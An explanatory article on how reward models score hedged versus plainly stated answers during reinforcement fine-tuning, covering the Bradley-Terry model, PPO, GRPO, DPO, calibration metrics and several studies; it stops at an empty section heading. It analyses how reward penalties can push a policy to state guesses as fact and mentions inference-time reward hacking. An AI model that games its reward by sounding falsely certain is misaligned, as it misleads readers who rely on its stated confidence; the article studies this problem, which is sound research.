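# How expressions of uncertainty interact with reward models in the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

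## What a reward model does and what counts as hedging

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. A scoring system gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In many training runs, the reward comes from a reward model, a second language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

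Answers often contain hedges, which are expressions of uncertainty such as "I think", "perhaps" or "I'm not entirely sure". The reward model scores hedges along with the rest of the text, so a hedge can change the reward even when the underlying answer stays the same. Fine-tuning can then make the policy hedge more or less often. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Whether that is a fault depends on what the lower score reflects, since some hedges accompany weak reasoning and others are accurate warnings about a hard question.

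### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model starts from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, and developers collect many such pairs. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in two steps. Give each answer a positive strength $p$, and let the probability that A beats B be A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Then write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number at all. The probability becomes

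$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. The effect of a hedge therefore has to be measured as a difference, and the hedging weight is an answer's score with the hedge minus its score without it. Suppose a correct answer leads an incorrect one by two points when neither is hedged. If hedging the correct answer lowers its score by one point, it still leads by one, and its chance of winning drops from 88% to 73%. If the hedge lowers its score by three points,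 it trails by one, and the unhedged incorrect answer wins 73% of the time.

Training fits the scores by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the pairs. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and large when it scores far below. The loss doesn't include the annotator's reasons for choosing. If a feature is more common in rejected answers, scoring answers that contain it lower can help reduce the loss, whether the feature is a factual error or the word "maybe".

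The reward model itself is an ordinary language model with a different last layer. A language model ends in a large matrix that turns its internal representation into one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In a reward model, as *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting such models, describes it, a single row takes the place of that matrix. This row is the reward head. *HARVE* (2026), a method for editing reward heads, writes the score as

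$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h$ the hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the text at the last layer) and $w$ the weights of the head. The usual choice for $h$ is the hidden state at the last real token. A hedge in the opening words therefore reaches the score only through the trace that it leaves in that final list of numbers. If the hedge shifts the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the score changes by exactly $w^\top \Delta h$.

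The many layers before this simple last step are complex, so the shift $\Delta h$ depends on the question, the answer and the wording. A hedge therefore doesn't change the reward by a fixed amount. To isolate its average effect, Fein and colleagues fill two templates, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" and "The answer is…", with the same answer to the same question.

### From a score to a policy

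Developers can use a reward model in several ways, and each passes any bias about hedging on to the policy slightly differently.

Much of the early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The reward minus this prediction is the advantage, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit the change, PPO stops rewarding a shift in a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one has moved in the favoured direction beyond a narrow band around 1. Developers also commonly penalize drift from a frozen copy of the starting model, measured as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

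Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group average. If two plain answers score 3 and two hedged answers with the same content score 2, the average is 2.5, so the plain answers become more likely and the hedged ones less likely. If all four had hedged and scored 2, every advantage would be zero, and the rewards for that prompt would not discourage hedging, however large the penalty. GRPO also typically gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as Lambert notes, so an "I think" in a long and otherwise good answer becomes more likely along with the rest of it.

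*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the ideal policy, the one that best trades reward against KL divergence. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant $\lambda$ is large when the KL penalty is weak. If hedging lowers an answer's reward by $c$ points, the odds of the hedged version against the plain version are multiplied by $e^{-\lambda c}$. With $c=1$ and $\lambda=2$, an answer that the starting model hedged half of the time would be hedged about 12% of the time under the ideal policy. Sampling from this policy is computationally infeasible and real training only approximates it, but the exponential explains how a modest penalty for hedging can produce a large change in style.

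Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the same relation to express the reward in terms of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's. It puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore treat DPO policies as implicit reward models and test them for the same biases.

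In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Here too, a small penalty on hedging can have a large effect. If half of the answers hedge and all are otherwise equally good, the best of four hedges only when all four do, which happens one time in sixteen.

### Rewards that come from elsewhere

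Instead of using a learned reward model, developers can prompt a general-purpose language model to grade an answer or compare two. This is known as an LLM judge. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. The instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. None of the instructions concerns expressed certainty, so how the judge treats a hedge comes from its earlier training.

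Many recent systems give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that it checks one at a time. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes it depend strongly on the quality of the grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) supports this with evidence that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed meaningfully changed the trained policy. A rubric may therefore reduce the effect of a judge's bias toward a particular tone without eliminating it.

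Automatic checks run the policy's code against tests, or compare its final number with a known solution, and typically give a reward of 1 or 0. "I think it's 42" and "It's 42" get the same reward, provided the program can find the 42, so hedging has no direct effect on the reward. *RubricHub* (2026) points out that such checks need a clear ground truth, which most requests for advice, explanation or argument lack. Tone is also hardest to separate from quality in responses to those requests.

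### Hedges, boosters and plain statements

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, sort the relevant phrases into weakeners, which express uncertainty, and strengtheners, which express certainty. The older linguistic words are hedge and booster. A claim with neither is a plain statement. Verbalized confidence is a level that the policy states outright, as a number or as low, medium or high. The capital of Mauritania, one of the examples that Zhou and colleagues use, can appear in all four forms:

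- Plain statement: "It's Nouakchott."
- Booster: "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott."
- Hedge: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."
- Verbalized confidence: "It's Nouakchott. Confidence: 9 out of 10."

Readers treat plain statements much like boosters, not as a neutral midpoint on this scale. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants in the United States trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time for both boosters and plain statements, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time for hedges. The sample is small and the task artificial, but the gap is large. A reward that moves a policy from hedges to plain statements can therefore change how much people trust it, even if the policy never writes "I'm certain".

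These categories are less clearly separated than the example suggests. Zhou and colleagues collected 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from the output of nine models, and they had to revise their search patterns six times before the classification passed 90% accuracy. They also found markers that fell between the two groups, and their participants disagreed widely about these. Automated counts of hedges have the same problem, because the result depends on the word list.

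Hedges also occur throughout longer answers, where they attach to premises as well as conclusions. Consider a short argument in the form of direct justification, meaning that it states its conclusion and its reasons as plain statements:

> The shop's sales fell because the council closed the road outside. Sales dropped in the week the closure began, while the owner's other shop, on an open road, sold as much as before.

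The hedged version has the same evidence and draws the same inference:

> Perhaps the shop's sales fell because the council closed the road outside. It seems that sales dropped in the week the closure began, while the owner's other shop, on an open road, possibly sold as much as before.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measure this kind of difference in the explanations that models give for moral verdicts. They count confidence markers such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtract uncertainty markers such as "perhaps", "seems" and "possibly", and divide by length to get a figure per 100 words. The direct version above comes out at 0. The hedged version, with three markers in 38 words, comes out at about −7.9.

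A count of this sort treats all three hedges alike, even though they qualify different kinds of claims. "Perhaps" qualifies a causal claim that two observations cannot settle, so some doubt is warranted. "It seems" and "possibly" qualify sales figures that the owner could look up. A reward model that lowered the score equally for all three would treat warranted and unwarranted doubt as the same defect. Conflation here means scoring a hedge as if it were a difference in the quality of the reasoning, whether or not the doubt is warranted. Detecting it requires comparing the drop in score with how much doubt the claim warrants.

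### Calibration

Calibration provides that comparison when answers are either right or wrong. A policy is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

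$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Suppose a policy answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right. On the other five it states 60% and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15, where zero would be perfect.

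ECE can be zero even when the stated confidence doesn't help the reader tell good answers from bad. The policy got six of the ten right, so it could have scored zero by stating 60% every time. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly picked incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Always stating 60% would give 0.5, the value for guessing. Leng and colleagues report ECE, AUROC and accuracy.

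Hedges come without numbers, so neither formula applies to them until someone decides what percentage "perhaps" stands for. A rougher check is how often hedged and boosted answers are right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on four-option questions, where guessing yields 25%, and found that answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%. Boosted answers were right far less often than their wording implied, but the hedges did carry information, since hedged answers were wrong more often. A reward model that lowers the score of hedged answers could therefore be responding to a real, if crude, correlation with error.

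### Neighbouring kinds of uncertainty

In the literature on reward models, "uncertainty" often refers to something other than hedges in the text, such as the policy's internal uncertainty. Researchers estimate this from the probabilities the policy gives to its tokens, or by asking it the same question repeatedly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 verdicts per dilemma from each model and computed how widely they spread, on a scale from 0, when all 15 agree, to 1, when they divide evenly among the five possible verdicts. They were right to measure this separately from the hedging words in the explanations, because a policy can give the same verdict all 15 times and still write "perhaps" in each explanation, or give conflicting verdicts and sound confident every time.

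A reward model's own scores can also be uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods that estimate this uncertainty, puts an interval around each reward, for example by training several reward heads and measuring how much their scores differ. When the intervals of two answers overlap, the model's ranking of them is uncertain. This may be because there was little training data on the topic, and it need not be related to whether either answer contains "I think".

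Finally, Khalaf and colleagues use "hedging" in a financial sense, for a method whose answers may contain no expressions of uncertainty. A reward model measures quality imperfectly, so choosing the top-scoring answer from more candidates increasingly favors answers whose scores are too high, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. To reduce this effect, the method limits how strongly selection depends on the reward, for instance by using fewer candidates.

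## How reward models score hedged and direct answers

Researchers measure the hedging weight by having a reward model score two versions of a reply that differ only in how certain the wording sounds. Three groups have published such tests since 2024, and all three found that the less certain version usually scores lower. In the two later tests, this also happened with poor answers, where a warning would have helped the reader.

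### Openings without an answer

Zhou and colleagues ran the earliest test, using a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model is built on DeBERTa, a small language model by current standards. The prompts asked for the capital of a country, and the replies followed 30 templates that language models commonly produce, giving 183 question-reply pairs. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, those with boosters 0.82, and those with hedges −1.86.

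Since only differences between scores matter, the important figure is the gap of 5.88 points between plain replies and hedges. The Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a win probability:

$$\sigma(5.88) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5.88}} \approx 0.997.$$

An average-scoring plain reply would therefore beat an average-scoring hedged reply 99.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues connect this penalty on hedging to annotators' choices in the reward model's training data.

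The reward model scored boosted replies 3.21 points below plain ones, although people in the same study relied on the two about equally often. If the model had scored certainty alone, boosted replies should have done at least as well as plain ones. It may lower the score for any preamble, whether "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure". Part of the penalty on hedges would then be unrelated to doubt. Comparing hedged with boosted replies removes that part if the model penalizes both kinds of preamble equally. The remaining gap is 2.67 points, which still gives the boosted reply a 94% chance of being preferred to the hedged one.

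A more serious limitation is that the model scored replies that stopped before naming a capital, such as "I think it's". The test therefore can't show whether naming the right city would have made up for the hedge. Fein and colleagues later gave the same reward model complete but wrong answers, and it scored the plain version higher than the hedged one in only 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the preference is much less reliable than 99.7%, though their questions and wording also differed, so the missing answers may not fully explain the gap.

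### Confidence scores on complete answers

Leng and colleagues used complete answers and replaced the hedging phrase with a number. They took their material from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. An added instruction asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after the answer. The researchers then attached the scores themselves, drawing a random whole number from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high confidence. They made four comparisons:

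| Comparison | The two texts | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The chosen and the rejected answer, without confidence scores | Whether the reward model can tell the answers apart |
| Chosen answer twice | The chosen answer with high and with low confidence | The effect of the number on a good answer |
| Rejected answer twice | The rejected answer with high and with low confidence | The effect of the number on a poorer answer |
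| Confidence reversed | The chosen answer with low confidence and the rejected one with high confidence | Whether the number can outweigh the difference in quality |

The main test covered ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a learned reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy whose DPO training makes it an implicit reward model. Without confidence scores, both usually ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one. When the same answer appeared twice, both favoured the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was chosen or rejected. When the rejected answer had high confidence and the chosen answer had low confidence, the rejected answer ranked higher much more often than it had without confidence scores.

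A well-calibrated reward model would also score the high-confidence copy of a chosen answer higher, because a good answer deserves high confidence. But it would score the low-confidence copy higher for rejected answers, and these models didn't. The reversed comparison shows that the effect is large enough to change which answer scores higher, even though the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets usually differ clearly in length, tone or correctness.

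A rejected answer isn't always wrong, though. In one test item, a user asks how to detail a car. The rejected answer reasonably recommends washing, polishing, waxing and vacuuming, and ends with "Confidence: 2". A reward model that scores this answer higher when it ends with an 8 isn't really rewarding confident error. Leng and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in the training data for another part of their study. They noticed that two answers to a maths problem often reach the same solution when their quality ratings are close, so they removed such pairs. Their four comparisons therefore show that a higher confidence number raises the score regardless of which answer people preferred, but they are weaker evidence of how reward models treat confident false statements.

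The hedging weight depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Leng and colleagues repeated the test on a wider set of reward models, with and without the instruction to give a confidence score. All of the models favoured high confidence with the instruction, and the pattern was similar but weaker without it. When the prompt doesn't ask for a score, "Confidence: 2" at the end of an answer is odd, and nothing explains that the scale runs to 10.

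### Hedged answers in five reward models

The most detailed measurements come from Fein and colleagues, who presented them at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they could separate true answers from false ones without relying on people's preferences. They also tested verbal hedging, using the template "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

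One of the five reward models is the DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. Three others, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, share a training procedure but start from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and a smaller Qwen3 (0.6 billion). The fifth, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from the same Llama model. The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper.

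The questions came from four benchmarks with more than 27,000 test questions in total. GSM8K-MC contains grade-school maths problems, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects. PlausibleQA contains factual questions, and the researchers kept the three most plausible wrong answers to each. They also took 18 varied tasks from BigBench. Current reward models do reasonably well on these benchmarks but still make mistakes, so their accuracy has room to fall when a hedge appears.

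The results are clearest for wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the hedged version of a wrong answer scored higher than the plain version. This figure would be near 50 for a reward model whose scores were unaffected by hedging, and near 100 for one that consistently scored the hedged version higher.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
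| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 |
| DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 |

Nineteen of the twenty figures are below 50, most of them far below. On maths problems, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher less than 1% of the time. Fein and colleagues write that all of the models score direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged ones. This is true of each model's average, but on PlausibleQA the Allen Institute model scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. The same phrase can evidently lower a model's scores on one kind of question and raise them on another.

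The four newer models penalised hedging most in maths. One possible reason is that anyone can check the answer to a grade-school problem, so "I'm not entirely sure" may be a worse sign there than on an obscure factual question. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary how much doubt a question warranted.

Fein and colleagues tested whether hedging a correct answer could make it score below an incorrect one. They measured how much accuracy fell when only the correct answer was hedged, compared with when both answers were plain. They report an average fall of 22.6%. This is a drop in percentage points rather than a relative decline, because the figures for individual models are in points and average 22.6.

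| Reward model | Plain correct beats plain wrong (%) | Hedged correct beats plain wrong (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 73 | 46 | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 76 | 53 | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 59 | 28 | 30.6 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 75 | 52 | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 50 | 40 | 9.4 |
| Average | 66 | 44 | 22.6 |

The last column contains the published drops. The hedged column is a simple average of the published rates for the four benchmarks, and the plain column adds the drop back to that average. Accuracy falls from about 66% to 44%, which is below the 50% expected from chance. This means that, on average, a wrong answer in plain words scored higher than a right answer with a hedge more often than not.

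This result compares the penalty for hedging with the reward for being right. A hedge reverses a correct ranking when it lowers the correct answer's score by more than that answer's lead over the wrong one. A drop of 22.6 percentage points means that this happened on about 23 of every 100 questions, after subtracting any cases in which the hedge helped. Raw scores would be harder to compare because each reward model has its own scale. On RewardBench 2, chosen answers lead rejected ones by an average of 10.7 points under the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model but only 2.8 under the Allen Institute model, so a one-point penalty for hedging would matter much more under the Allen Institute model.

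Better reward models don't have smaller drops in accuracy. The Llama-based Skywork model scores 89.4% on RewardBench 2, the highest of the five, and has the second-largest drop. DeBERTa scores 26.4% and has the smallest drop, but this doesn't show that it treats hedged answers fairly. It picks the correct plain answer only about half of the time, as guessing would, so it has little accuracy to lose when answers are hedged.

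Some hedges might still lower an answer's score less because the question is difficult for the reward model. To check this, Fein and colleagues divided the questions by whether the model ranked the correct plain answer first, then compared the plain and hedged versions of that answer in each group. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the plain version won less often on the questions the model had got wrong, and in the other it won 100% of the time in both groups. For the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model on PlausibleQA, the plain version won 95.0% of the time on the questions the model got right and 78.9% on the others. For the Allen Institute model on the same benchmark, the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. On maths, the two groups hardly differed for the four newer models, with the plain version winning at least 99% of the time in both.

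This difference suggests that the models respond to real difficulty, but the way the questions were divided could produce some of it. A plain answer that happens to get a high score is more likely both to rank first and to beat its own hedged version. DeBERTa gives a sense of how large this effect might be, because it performs at chance and which questions it gets right should be mostly luck, yet its figures still differ by 14 to 17 points between the two groups. Many of the differences for the newer models are no larger than that. The 61-point difference for the Allen Institute model is much harder to explain this way.

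Fein and colleagues also ran a version of Leng and colleagues' confidence test, using the labels low, medium and high because some models favoured particular numbers on a longer scale. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first and which label gave that answer its highest score. They calculated the Spearman correlation between these two measures, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no association. The Llama-based Skywork model had the highest correlation at 0.35, followed by the Allen Institute model at 0.27, the two Qwen-based models at 0.18 and 0.07, and DeBERTa at 0.00.

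The Llama-based Skywork model is therefore the best of the five at matching confidence labels to its own accuracy, but it is also among those that penalize hedging phrases most. A complete inability to connect confidence with difficulty can't explain its low scores for "I'm not entirely sure". It may have learned to score explicit confidence labels differently from hesitant wording.

### The ideal order

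To call these patterns a bias, Fein and colleagues need a standard of how a good reward model would behave. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for the version with expressed uncertainty. The ideal order, for a reward model that is capable at the task, is

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

A direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. A hedge may lead the reader to check the answer, which wastes time if the answer is correct but reduces the harm if it is wrong.

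The newer reward models nearly always satisfy the first inequality and nearly always violate the last. The order also implies that a hedged correct answer should score higher than a plain wrong one, but for 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it did not in more than half of the comparisons.

A fixed penalty for hedging violates the order by scoring hedged wrong answers below plain wrong ones, and a fixed bonus violates it by scoring hedged correct answers above plain correct ones. A reward model that ignores hedges satisfies the order only because ties are allowed. To do better, a model has to lower the score for hedging when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong, so it needs some information about which answers are right.

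When a reward model can't determine whether an answer is correct, it is reasonable for the hedged version to score higher, even if the answer turns out to be true. Fein and colleagues apply this looser standard when they judge their own correction to the models. On questions a model gets wrong, they count the correction as a success if the hedged version of the correct answer then scores higher than the direct one.

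The order is harder to justify when a correct answer is a lucky guess. Suppose a policy has almost no information about Palau and correctly guesses that the capital is Ngerulmud. The plain statement "It's Ngerulmud" then scores above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Ngerulmud", although the hedged version reflects the policy's uncertainty more accurately. It seems wrong to give the highest score to a guess stated as fact.

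One reply is that the reward model can't detect a guess because it receives only the text. "It's Ngerulmud" is the same text whether the policy knew the answer or made it up, so any method that scores the text alone must give it the same reward in both cases. The reader of this one answer is also better off with the direct version, which is correct and doesn't need checking.

The stronger reply is that training doesn't depend on one answer. A policy that guesses will often be wrong, and then the order gives the plain version the lowest score. Whether guessing in plain words pays depends on two gaps. Let $a = r(C) - r(C{+}U)$ be what the plain version gains when the answer is right, and let $b = r(I{+}U) - r(I)$ be what it loses when the answer is wrong. If both are positive and the policy is right with probability $p$, the plain version earns more on average when

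$$pa > (1-p)b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to a correct answer stated plainly, 2 to a correct answer that is hedged, 1 to a wrong answer that is hedged, and 0 to a wrong answer stated plainly. Hedging then loses a point when the answer is right and gains one when it is wrong, so plain wording scores higher on average only when the policy is right more than half of the time. If the policy is right about 40% of the time on some type of question, it averages about 1.2 points by stating its answers plainly and 1.4 by hedging them.

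Scores of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0 also follow the ideal order, but they make $a$ 2 and $b$ only 0.1. Plain wording then has the higher expected score whenever the policy is right more than about 5% of the time, so the policy maximizes its score by stating nearly every guess as a fact. If $a$ is instead 0.1 and $b$ is 1, hedging has the higher expected score whenever the policy is right less than about 91% of the time, and readers would get warnings on many answers that are very probably correct.

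So it can be acceptable to score a lucky guess above an honest hedge, but only if plain wrong answers score far enough below hedged wrong ones. The ideal order doesn't guarantee this because it ranks the four cases without fixing the distances between them. On most questions, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested even score the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, which makes $b$ negative. The plain version then scores higher whether the answer is right or wrong, so hedging is never worthwhile, however unsure the language model is.

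The ideal order also ignores how well an answer is reasoned. Someone who draws a conclusion from thin evidence should express doubt even if the conclusion later proves true. A reward meant to encourage careful reasoning could reasonably rank that hedged conclusion above the same conclusion stated without the hedge, which the ideal order forbids. The order can't be applied when nobody can tell whether the answer is correct, as with the cause of the shop's falling sales in the earlier example. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover tasks with checkable answers, while many important tasks are open-ended.

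### What a single template leaves out

Using one fixed phrase keeps the question and answer identical in both versions, so the difference in score must come from the wording of the opening. It is less clear which aspect of the wording is responsible.

"I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is a fairly strong hedge, and a reward model might lower the score much less for milder phrases. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" 8% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's", 52% for "It seems likely it's" and 64% for "I believe it's". Leng and colleagues also did not test moderate confidence, since they compared only confidence scores of 0 to 3 with scores of 7 to 10.

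The hedge also adds seven words to a very short answer. Given how DeBERTa scored boosters, some of the penalty may be for having any preamble. The template test by Fein and colleagues compares only the hedged and plain versions, so it does not separate the effect of hedging from the effect of having a preamble. Adding a booster of the same length, such as "I'm completely sure, and I know that the answer is", or a neutral opening would help separate them.

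Where a hedge appears and whether it is explained may also affect the score. The template puts the doubt at the start and gives no reason for it. A writer might instead state the answer first and add that two sources give different dates. The reader then knows what to check, and a reward model could treat the hedge as useful information. Longer answers can also hedge one premise and state the rest plainly, which isn't possible in a single sentence with a single claim.

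The template expresses the same amount of doubt about every question, from simple sums to specialist problems in law or medicine, so the average penalty mixes silly hedges with sensible ones. Sorting the questions by whether the reward model gets them right is only a rough proxy for how much doubt the evidence warrants. The sorting also depends on the reward model's knowledge, but the hedge is supposed to reflect the policy's.

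The results also may not apply to LLM judges, which receive instructions about what to grade and can write out their reasons before scoring.

Finally, the template is in English. Zhou and colleagues, who also studied only English, note that people use hedges and boosters very differently across languages, contexts and cultures. Where a phrase like "I think" is a routine courtesy, it may appear in both good and bad answers in the preference data, and a reward model trained on that data would be less likely to penalize it. A direct translation of the template could therefore produce a different penalty for the same question and answer.

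## What annotators and preference data teach reward models about hedging

Reward models learn to score answers from people's choices between them, so a penalty on hedging should show up in those choices. Zhou and colleagues looked for it in four public datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model they had tested. Two came from OpenAI, one with answers to questions and one with summaries. The third was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless models, and the fourth contained synthetic pairs of replies to instructions.

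### Small differences in the training pairs

Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. They found boosters in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones.

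Boosters such as "I'm certain" were slightly less common in the texts annotators chose than in those they rejected, so annotators did not favour certainty for its own sake. Zhou and colleagues had suspected that they did, because the finished models sound so confident. Training on these pairs therefore teaches a reward model to lower the score of "I'm not sure" but not to raise the score of "I'm certain". Consistent with this, the reward model scored plain replies highest, boosted replies next and hedged replies lowest.

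The evidence against hedges is weaker than that order suggests. Boosted texts lost to plain ones by the same 9% as hedged texts did, so only the direct comparison between hedged and boosted texts shows a penalty specific to hedging. The three figures are also inconsistent with each other. If plain texts lead boosted ones by about 9%, and boosted texts lead hedged ones by about 8%, plain texts should lead hedged ones by about 17%, not 9%. Each comparison uses different pairs, which may explain the mismatch.

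These differences are also tiny beside the reward model's penalty. Suppose the 9% means that plain texts won 54.5% of their pairs against hedged texts and lost 45.5%, which is the more generous way to read it. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula gives the difference in score that would produce this result:

$$r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{hedged}} = \ln\frac{0.545}{0.455} \approx 0.18.$$

The reward model put plain replies about 5.9 points above hedged ones, more than thirty times as far.

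Some of this mismatch probably comes from the test, where a reply such as "I think it's" contains almost nothing except the hedge. In the training data, a hedge may be one phrase among many sentences. The raw counts may also understate how much annotators dislike hedging, because annotators often prefer longer texts, which have more room for a "perhaps". The training pairs can explain why the reward model penalizes hedged replies, but most of the penalty's size remains unexplained.

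### What a hedge is worth to a reader

Annotators may have good reasons to rate hedged answers lower. In the first reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people usually looked up the answer after reading a hedge, so hedges make more work for the reader. To find out when looking up the answer was worth the effort, the researchers turned the task into a game with points.

Each player got 50 questions about obscure capital cities, with help from an AI agent called Marvin. Marvin gave an answer with a hedge or a booster, and the player either relied on it or looked the answer up. Relying on a correct answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Players got feedback after every round. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them, or never did, would finish with zero.

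Relying on an answer that is correct with probability $p$ earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Most players didn't know the capitals, so they had to judge $p$ from Marvin's wording.

One group of 25 players saw boosters only on correct answers and hedges only on wrong ones. In the early rounds, these players relied on 94% of boosted answers and 7% of hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and nearly 1%. Over the whole game, they made the right decision 97% of the time. A player who followed the wording perfectly would finish with 25 points instead of zero.

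A second group saw five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds, and Marvin's wording was reliable for the remaining 30. Players relied on these confident errors 73% of the time. They made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, when they could have trusted the wording completely. They also became slightly worse at reading hedges. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in Zhou and colleagues' comparison group.

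In a third group, Marvin hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players did worse than the second group at first, making the right decision 66% of the time, but recovered to 98% once the wording became reliable. Misplaced confidence therefore did more lasting harm than needless doubt. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

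An annotator who compares two answers to one prompt sees only part of the trade-off between plain and hedged answers. In the game, a correct plain answer earns a point and a hedged answer that the reader looks up earns nothing, so the plain answer's advantage is obvious. But the annotator notices a confident error only by checking the facts, and the comparison doesn't capture how that error affects the way readers treat later answers.

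### Bias or a judgment about usefulness

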